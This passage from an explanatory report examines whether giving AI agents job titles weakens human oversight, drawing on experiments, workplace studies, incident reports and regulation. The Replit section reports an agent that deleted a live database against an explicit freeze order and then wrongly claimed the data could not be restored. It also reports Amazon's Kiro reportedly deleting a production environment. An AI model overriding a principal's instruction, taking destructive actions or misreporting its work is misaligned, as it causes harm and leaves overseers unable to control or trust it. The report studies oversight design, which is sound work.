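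The researchers had not introduced the coding agent as an employee. The interviews and the experiment therefore support the view that people relax their oversight because of an agent's record, the stakes and the effort involved. They can't show whether a job title would have made the participants worse at overseeing the agent.

### An AI teammate in the team chat

Google's Team Agent comes closer to an AI employee. More than 20 teams used it over five months, and it posted over 11,000 responses in that time. Its developers instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate and not just a tool.

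The users Qadri and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the agent was a teammate. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more because of its social manner. A user elsewhere said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Users also disagreed about whether it should criticize them. One wanted it to call people out as a good program manager would, while others thought feedback should come only from a human manager. Users had to work out for themselves who could give the agent orders and which conversations it should see, and some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats it could not read.

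An employer's label can therefore fail to change how staff see a system, which counts against any claim that the label alone weakens oversight. Several users of Team Agent did not see it as infallible. One felt the need to "watch its every action", and another had learned early on not to trust it and started ignoring it. By contrast, Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* quotes Jenna Young, one of the consultancy's executives, who thinks people see a personified agent as infallible.

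The interviews also contain the best workplace evidence for the opposite conclusion. One user described a "bystander effect" in group chats. When somebody asked for help, the agent would react to the message without helping, and colleagues took the reaction as a sign that a person was dealing with it. "People don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it," the user said.

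This is similar to social loafing, and the agent was probably easier to mistake for a colleague because it had its own account. But an automatic confirmation from ordinary software might cause the same confusion. This is also one person's impression, and nobody counted how many requests for help went unanswered before and after the agent was introduced.

Qadri and colleagues think the word "tool" leaves out an agent's initiative, but they also object to "teammate". Calling an agent a teammate suggests that it can answer for its mistakes as a colleague would, which they think creates "dangerous murkiness" about accountability. They would rather treat agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", with explicit rules about who is responsible for them.

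The study gives some support to both the worry about calling an agent a teammate and the worry about calling it a tool. The evidence against "tool" is stronger, because the interviews include clear cases of the agent acting on its own. The warning about accountability is based mostly on the researchers' reasoning. All the users worked for one technology company, and the study didn't compare them with teams that used the same agent under a plainer description.

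### People who hand over the work and keep the worry

In *When AI works, employees worry*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) surveyed 642 hybrid workers twice, seven weeks apart. Workers who relied more on delegating tasks to AI also reported worrying more outside working hours about how the work was going, whether the output was good enough, and what errors they might have to correct later. Those who worried more also dwelt more on work and found it harder to switch off. These findings count against the idea that delegating to AI makes people feel the work is no longer theirs.

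The survey is evidence of how responsible people feel, not of whether they check the work, because someone can lose sleep over a memo and still approve it unread. The survey also doesn't show that AI caused the worry, since people in more demanding jobs might both delegate more and worry more. The questions were about AI at work in general, so employees who supervise a named agent might feel differently.

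*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* also suggests that people don't expect AI to take responsibility from them. Workers cared more about human colleagues owning their mistakes than about AI doing so. They wanted AI to show what its output was based on and how certain it was, mainly so that they could assess the work and catch errors. These preferences suggest that workers expect to do some checking, but don't show that they actually do it, since checking takes more effort than stating a preference.

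Some employees have little to check because the AI system makes the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined workers in health care, finance and management and sorted their AI systems into assistants, arbiters and managers. In finance, underwriting software approved or refused loans and staff told the customer, a division of work that would stay the same if the software were called something else.

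People who use agents outside work don't agree on what overseeing them means. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two new Reddit communities in January and February 2026. One was about OpenClaw, software people use to run their own agents, and the other was about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. They collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments and used a program to sort the discussions into topics based on which words tend to occur together.

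Researchers who compared the OpenClaw and Moltbook communities concluded that both talked about "human control" but meant different things by it. OpenClaw users mostly meant permissions, costs and stopping unwanted actions. The Moltbook community was more concerned with identity and trust, such as whether to treat an agent as an authority. This might mean that people who see agents as social actors ask what an agent is before asking what it has done. But the two groups formed for different purposes, which could explain the difference on its own.

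The statistics also need careful reading, because one analyst decided what each topic was about. The shared model assigns 79% of the Moltbook discussion to "reliability and execution risk", but that figure apparently comes from a topic whose most common words include "agent", "human", "post" and "people", which don't seem closely related to reliability. The study doesn't favor any of the three views, and it doesn't report how carefully anyone checked an agent's work.

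### Whether people report an AI system's errors

There is very little evidence on whether staff report an AI system's errors more or less readily than a colleague's or an ordinary tool's. To find out, researchers could show people the same recurring fault, describe its source as a tool, an AI employee or a human, and count how many tell a supervisor. No published study appears to have done this.

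The closest experiment on correcting errors comes from Greek schools. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grader had. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers only had to decide what mark to give.

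Teachers tended to correct overly harsh marks less when they came from the AI than when they came from a colleague. Their own marks were on average 1.59 points away from the fair one after the AI's grading, compared with 1.39 after a colleague's. The source made no significant difference when the mark was too generous.

The headline figure is a 22% larger gap with the AI, but those two averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, which is presumably larger because it adjusts for other differences between the teachers. That adjustment should usually be small in a randomized experiment, so 14% may be the safer number.

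Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was capable and responsible. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less favorably than the colleague in both versions. Teachers in this experiment were slower to overrule a machine than a person, at least when the machine was strict. Calling an AI a "colleague" might make staff more willing to correct it if they treated it like a human colleague, but the managers in the earlier experiment did not treat it that way.

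A teacher who changes a mark corrects one error without telling the school that its grading software is too harsh. The experiment didn't give teachers a chance to report that wider problem.

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants instructed either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting a die roll. Inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people saw the instructions and could pay to flag one, which took away the instructor's gain and gave it to the charity. They flagged the more unethical instructions more often, but whether an instruction went to a human or an AI made no difference to how often they flagged it.

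The presence of an AI agent doesn't seem to discourage people from speaking up, even when they lose something by it. But these observers were reporting a person's misconduct. Someone who would report a dishonest boss might not bother to report that an AI agent keeps misreading invoices.

HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. In the survey, 28% of employees said they had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior because they feared retaliation. That retaliation would come from people, perhaps managers who had championed the system. Without a matching question about reporting colleagues' errors, the survey can't show that AI makes reporting harder.

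AI errors can also go unreported because only the employee who used the AI knows it was involved. *Why Hide AI Use?*, a study of marketing work, describes employees who use AI and conceal its part in the finished product. If that product contains a false figure, the employee can't easily blame the AI without admitting to using it, and colleagues will probably attribute the mistake to the employee. An agent that appears on the organization chart and is named on its memos is much harder to hide. Giving AI a formal role might therefore lead to more reports of AI errors, because people would know which errors were the AI's. That would support the view that treating AI as staff can help oversight, but it is speculation without a count of such reports.

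### Failures at Replit, Amazon and Google

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was nine days into a coding experiment with an AI agent from the software company Replit when he found that it had deleted a live company database despite his order to freeze all changes. The agent initially reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

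Lemkin seems to have been an attentive supervisor. He worked with the agent day after day and found that its statement about the data was wrong. The weakness was that the freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without touching the code. Heath Ledger's inability to release money is a safeguard of this kind.

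Lemkin's language shows how hard it is to tell from an incident what someone thought of a system. As he became frustrated, he nicknamed the agent "Replie" and had it write an apology email, according to Tom's Hardware. But he also wrote, in a post quoted by The Stack, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool." The nickname looks like a pun on "lie". If so, he was personifying the agent because he distrusted it, whereas the case against AI employees depends on people personifying a system first and becoming less careful as a result.

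Masad wrote that the "Replit agent" had deleted the data, but he also called the deletion "unacceptable", and NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. People can evidently say that software did something and still accept responsibility for it.

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". An Amazon spokesperson blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

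Both accounts could be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and been able to do so only because an engineer's permissions were too broad. The accounts differ over which of these counts as the cause, a question the bank-hacking story also raised. Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Kiro. But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a different outage on a bug in its automation software.

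Amazon employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum page that appears to reproduce the Financial Times article. In the December incident and a second one that did not affect customers, the engineers did not need another person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have.

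If that is accurate, Amazon made nearly the opposite mistake to the one critics of AI employees describe, because it treated the agent as part of the engineer and not as a separate actor whose changes needed their own review. This supports the argument that the word "tool" can hide the need for supervision. But the evidence is thin. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the information came from four unnamed people, and Amazon never published its internal report. Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards".

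Researchers asked people involved in a much smaller failure at Google how they saw the system. Team Agent had wrongly flagged differences between successive drafts of some documents as contradictions, leaving a large number of comments saying that things were wrong or needed updating. Developers arrived the next day to many notifications and lost part of the morning dealing with them. The user who described this to Qadri and colleagues was the one who insisted that teammates are human.

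| | Replit's agent | Amazon's Kiro | Google's Team Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | It deleted a live database | It reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a working system | It filled documents with false corrections |
| Who was meant to check | Lemkin, who had ordered a freeze | The engineer, with no second approver | Apparently nobody, before the comments appeared |
| How the problem surfaced | Lemkin found the deletion | A 13-hour interruption, then a press report | Notifications the next day |
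| Whom the organization held responsible | Replit's chief executive accepted the company's fault | The user who had set the permissions | Not recorded |
| Signs that people saw it as an agent | Mixed: a nickname and an apology email, but also "a tool" | Reportedly the reverse: an extension of its operator | Mixed: a friendly persona, which this user rejected |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that a person approved bad work because an "employee" had done it. The agents at Replit and Amazon caused the damage immediately, without producing a draft that anyone could review, so better limits on what they could do would have helped more than closer review.

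### Why incidents can't show what a label does

Even a long list of failures would not show whether giving agents job titles causes them. Suppose firms run 1,000 agents with titles and 1,000 otherwise identical agents without, and ten in each group cause a serious failure in the same year. "AI employee goes rogue" makes a good headline, so journalists write about six of the failures by titled agents and only two of the others. A list compiled from news stories would include three times as many failures by titled agents, even though the titles made no difference.

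The news also leaves out the occasions when oversight worked. If a manager notices that an AI agent has matched an invoice to the wrong order and rejects the payment, the error doesn't make the news. To compare agents with and without job titles, a researcher needs to know how many errors each kind made and how many of them people caught, but incident reports contain only the errors that got through.

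Incident reports seldom record what staff called a system before it failed. Engineers who investigate an outage look for the faulty command and the missing permission, and have little reason to ask whether the team thought of the software as a colleague. What people say afterwards is a poor substitute, because someone who has just lost a database may start talking about an agent that "panicked" or "lied" after months of thinking of it as a program. A firm could learn more from its incidents if it recorded beforehand how it had presented each agent to staff, what the agent could do without approval, and how many of its errors reviewers were catching.

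## What each view recommends, and what has been tested

A finance director who suspects that managers approve Heath Ledger's memos without reading the invoices could drop the system's job title, give each manager fewer packets, or teach managers to supervise the system. Each remedy follows from one of the three views, and a firm could combine them. But most of the evidence comes from laboratories or from companies describing their own practice. No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on AI agents in a working office and counted the errors that managers missed.

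### Dropping the job title and naming an owner

If job titles weaken oversight, the simplest remedy is to take Heath Ledger off the organization chart and call it the invoice tool. Most managers probably wouldn't object. In their experiment with managers, Wiles and colleagues found that only about a third of the tool group were comfortable with an AI agent on the chart. Even at firms that already list agents, the figure was just over 40%.

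A chart has one practical use, which is to show people which agents exist and what they do. A register can do this without titles or performance reviews. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and tracking these identities centrally.

The experiment suggests that dropping the title might help at firms that list agents on their organization charts, but gives no reason to expect a change at other firms. It tested only a description that managers read once. Nobody has tested removing the title from a system that staff have worked with for a year. Those staff may still see it as a colleague, especially if it keeps its own inbox.

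Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms using the titles make one person answerable for each agent, set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and ensure that second checks add to careful review instead of replacing it. They don't tell firms to give up the titles. The advice on second checks matters because nearly everyone in the experiment asked for one when asking was free. If a firm offers free second checks, two people may handle nearly every packet without either reading it properly.

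One safeguard is to have the first reviewer record their findings before passing the packet on, and to hide those notes from the second reviewer. Pairs who worked this way in the mammogram-like task found many more targets than one person alone, but the method roughly doubles the staff time for each packet.

Nobody seems to have tested whether appointing a named owner makes anyone check more. The experiments on accountability had mixed results, and most of the encouraging ones involved students.

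Naming one person may also leave some responsibilities unassigned. In a case study in the framework, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts reports among four parties. The "use case owner" is responsible for whether the firm should be using the agent this way and whether suitable oversight exists. The people who use the drafts review and approve each one, and a risk team and the developers have the other two roles. If a firm names only an owner for Heath Ledger, the owner and the manager who approved a duplicate payment may each assume that the other is responsible for it.

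### The moral crumple zone

Suppose Heath Ledger produces 1,000 packets a month and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing them all this way would take 100 hours. If the firm gives the named owner 20 hours a month, the owner can review 200 packets carefully or spend 72 seconds on each of the 1,000, but is responsible for all of them either way.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic, and the pilots had to handle a situation they had little practice with because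 the automation had been reliable for years. They then received much of the blame.

This is nearly the reverse of the accountability wedge. Wiles and colleagues worry that people will blame software that cannot be held accountable, while Elish worries that they will blame a human who had little control. Both can happen over the same payment if the manager blames the system and the finance director blames the manager. Naming an owner makes clear whom the firm can discipline, but it doesn't help that person prevent the mistake.

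Poland's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers had formal authority to overrule it. But according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, which draws on a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases and too little training, and nobody had told them when overruling it was justified. Some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they drew attention from above, so advisers had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the algorithm.

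*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns about oversight that gives people the responsibility "but not the agency, to prevent harm". It argues that overseers need enough understanding to recognize when to step in and enough control to do it. The owner of Heath Ledger would therefore need time to read what they sign, and the power to pause the system or limit how many packets it sends. IMDA also suggests blocking an agent's actions by default when its supervisor is unreachable. That would stop the system from acting without its owner's supervision, but suppliers would have to wait for payment whenever the owner was ill.

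### Giving people less to check

If the real problem is volume, the firm can hire more reviewers or ask people to check less. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments, and for unusual behavior.

Tencent does something similar with CodeBuddy, its coding agent. By default, the agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. Tencent lets users relax the settings for low-risk projects so they don't tire of approving everything. The case study gives no figures on whether engineers catch more bad commands as a result.

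Whether selective checking is better depends on what the firm wants to protect. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours for 1,000 packets, and errors are equally common in large and small invoices. If they skim every packet, they catch a quarter of the errors. If they instead read the 400 packets with the largest invoices carefully, they catch half of the errors in those, which is 20% of all errors. But those 400 account for 90% of the money, so careful reading catches errors in invoices worth about 45% of the money affected, compared with about 25% for skimming.

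| | Share of all errors caught | Share of the money at risk protected |
|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 25% | 25% |
| Read the 400 largest carefully | 20% | 45% |

Reading the large invoices carefully protects much more money, even though reviewers catch fewer errors. But nobody then looks at the small invoices. A dishonest supplier who learns the cutoff can send five small bills instead of one large one, and the software could get steadily worse at handling small invoices without anyone noticing. Reading a few small invoices at random each week would eventually reveal both problems, though it would leave less time for the large ones.

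### Planting errors to see whether people check

A firm also needs to know whether its reviewers are doing their job. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent does, and how quickly they respond. Reviewers who rarely override the agent may be approving everything, and those who respond very quickly may be tired or trust the agent too much.

Both figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The override rate is 1% if Heath Ledger makes errors on 1% of packets and the manager catches them all, but it is also 1% if Heath Ledger makes errors on 10% and the manager catches one in ten. The same problem arises with Viogén, which Spanish police use to score the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. People Managing People reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, which could mean that the system is very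 good or that officers have stopped forming their own opinions. Response times can mislead too, as they would have in the circuit-board experiment.

The firm can avoid the first problem by planting errors. It adds packets with known mistakes to the normal flow and counts how many the reviewers catch, so the result doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

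Planting errors could also give people more reason to check. As Yin, Su and Li showed, the bonus needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. If the firm plants errors in a further share q of packets and rewards people for catching those too, the reviewer meets an error in roughly p + q of them, and the bonus grows in proportion to

1 / (p + q)

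When the software's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Planting errors in 2% of packets reduces that to about 1.4 times, because reviewers still see an error in about one packet in 48.

The measurement takes some patience. To estimate a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, the firm needs roughly

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 planted errors

At 20 a month, that takes about five months and just under ten hours of reviewing time. The estimate covers the whole team, so judging individuals would take far longer.

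This can go wrong in several ways. If a reviewer misses a planted duplicate and nothing blocks the payment, the test itself causes the firm to pay a supplier twice. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the fakes. And if a firm punishes reviewers for a low catch rate without asking whether they had time to read the packets, it creates a moral crumple zone, using the test results to blame people for failures they may not have been able to prevent.

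### Keeping the role and adding limits, records and training

Supporters of the third view would keep Heath Ledger's job title and improve its supervision. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, on spinellis.gr, argues that delegating work to an AI agent resembles delegating it to people. If so, firms already know many of the precautions. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson hid huge losses. He could do this partly because he also ran the office that settled the trades. By the same logic, the agent that drafts a payment memo shouldn't also check it.

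Limits are the easiest part to adopt. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based on what they can do, what data they use and how closely people watch them. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick approval process, while those at the highest need software that enforces the rules as they run. IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions, because a system without access to a database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. But MSD's account, like the framework's other case studies, comes from the company itself, and it doesn't compare error rates before and after MSD adopted the levels.

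Firms should be more careful about managing agents by targets, as the logistics company with the agent called Orion does. People Managing People describes an online experiment, led by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them:

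| How people instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for it to learn from | about 50% |
| Turned a dial between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

Participants could earn at most 60 cents, so the exact figures may not carry over to an office. The experiment also measured how honest people's instructions were, not how well they checked the results. But it suggests that a vague goal makes it easier for people to ask for something they wouldn't do themselves. For example, "Reduce late payments" leaves open whether Heath Ledger may recommend paying doubtful invoices, which an instruction like "Hold any invoice that differs from the order by more than 2%" would settle.

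To keep a performance record for an agent, someone has to write down when people disagree with it. According to Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect interviewed by People Managing People, companies usually record the final decision but not always the fact that a person overruled the system. A log of overrides would show what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, but only the mistakes that people noticed, so an agent whose invoices nobody reads would have a clean record even if it made many errors.

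The evidence on training is mixed. Training in the cockpit experiment made students less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. A trained manager might similarly question a strange memo but still miss a duplicate invoice that the memo doesn't mention. IMDA also wants reviewers to know the subject well enough to judge the agent's work. That may become harder if, as IMDA warns could happen, people lose basic skills because agents take over entry-level tasks. Future managers, for example, might never have matched invoices by hand.

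### What law and official guidance settle

The four texts below are mainly about who is accountable for an AI system, and they differ in how binding they are. None of them mentions AI job titles.

**The EU's AI Act.** Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

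These duties don't apply yet. The European Union has postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as AI for hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for those that fall under existing product safety laws. Software that matches invoices to orders probably isn't in either group.

Being aware of a bias is also not enough to overcome it. In the cockpit experiments, telling people they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Article 26 separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement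 comes closer to preventing a moral crumple zone, but its start date has also moved.

Article 14 is strictest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule does not determine how carefully they check.

**Moffatt v. Air Canada.** In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for bereaved travelers. It wrongly wrote that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, and the airline later refused him the discount. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own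 actions, and rejected that claim. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not set out what checks would have been enough or which employee should have made them. Calling the chatbot an employee would hardly have helped the airline, since employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work.

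**California's AB 316**, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A person who sues therefore still has to make a case.

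Defendants can still present evidence that another person or company was at fault. If a supplier sued the vendor of an invoice system, the vendor could not blame the software, but it could argue that the manager who approved the payment was at fault. The law therefore closes the accountability wedge in court but does not rule out a moral crumple zone.

**Singapore's framework** is guidance, not law. In it, IMDA states that the organizations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. The current version dates from May 20, 2026, with an update on June 5. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists the advice on override rates and response times among the additions.

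It comes closest of the four to addressing labels, because it warns that "anthropomorphic design" may influence the people overseeing an agent. It also deals most directly with how people check agents, recommending that firms keep approval requests short and ask for a written justification before high-risk approvals. But it cites no evidence that firms following this advice catch more errors.

Under all four, a person or an organization is accountable for the harm, not the AI system. But none determines how carefully staff check the system's work. A firm that expects to pay for its software's mistakes may give reviewers more time, or it may only add a line to their contracts.

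### A trial that a firm could run

A firm with a few hundred reviewers could test the job title on its own staff. It would prepare a batch of 40 packets, with errors planted in eight of them, and give every reviewer the same batch and the same 20 minutes. Chance would decide which of two descriptions each person reads:

- "The invoice tool prepared these packets. Our department has used it for six months."
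- "Heath Ledger, our AI employee, prepared these packets. Heath has been in our department for six months."

The descriptions should differ only in the label. Those in the managers' experiment also made the AI employee seem more experienced than the tool.

| What to measure | How | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | F1 | People who flag nothing must still get a score |
| Checking time | Minutes with the invoice or order open, as opposed to the memo | People can look at a page without taking it in |
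| Second checks requested | A button that costs the reviewer two of their 20 minutes | If asking is free, nearly everyone will ask |
| Problems reported | A separate form that goes to the team running the system | Flagging a packet is not the same as reporting a fault |

To keep the people who flag nothing, the firm can calculate F1 as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed errors)

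This gives the same answer as the usual formula, except that it scores these reviewers as zero. For the problem reports, three of the eight errors should be the same fault, such as one supplier's invoices always being matched to the wrong order. The firm can then see whether people who think an "employee" made the mistake are less likely to report that it keeps happening.

The number of reviewers depends on the size of the effect the firm wants to detect (δ) and on how much scores vary from person to person (the standard deviation, σ). For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

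n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The managers' experiment implies a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the reported effect in firms with agents on their charts was a fall of about 0.07:

n = 2 × 0.2² × 2.8² / 0.07² ≈ 128

Without rounding, the standard deviation is closer to 0.207, which raises the estimate to 138, so the firm needs roughly 130 to 140 reviewers per group. About 12% of the managers in the experiment never submitted their documents. To allow for a similar dropout rate, the firm would need to recruit about 157 reviewers per group, or 314 in all. The test would take around 105 hours of staff time, plus the work of preparing the packets.

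That may not be enough. A direct comparison of the tool and AI-employee groups in those firms found an effect closer to 0.05, which would take 250 to 270 reviewers per group to detect. Detecting a change in problem reports also takes more reviewers. If 20% of the tool group report the recurring fault, the firm needs about 200 reviewers per group to have a good chance of noticing that the label has cut the figure to 10%.

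A smaller firm could have each person review two batches, one under each description, in random order. If people who do well on one batch tend to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.5), about 64 reviewers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.07. But the reviewers would see both descriptions and might guess what the trial is about.

The same trial could also test the effect of naming an owner. A randomly chosen half of each group would read that they personally answer for every payment they approve. The firm could compare everyone who read this with everyone who didn't without adding reviewers. It would need about four times as many reviewers to find out whether the statement cancels the effect of the job title, because it would be comparing differences between groups half the size.

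The firm should tell reviewers beforehand that nobody will use their scores against them, and it should choose its main measure before seeing any results. Reviewers will probably check more carefully than usual because they know it is a test. A 20-minute session also can't show what happens after six months of clean packets, so the firm would have to keep planting errors in the real work to find out.

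With 138 reviewers per group, the trial's margin of error is about 0.05 in either direction. If the estimated difference is zero, a fall of 0.07 is unlikely, but the job title could still be lowering scores by 0.03.
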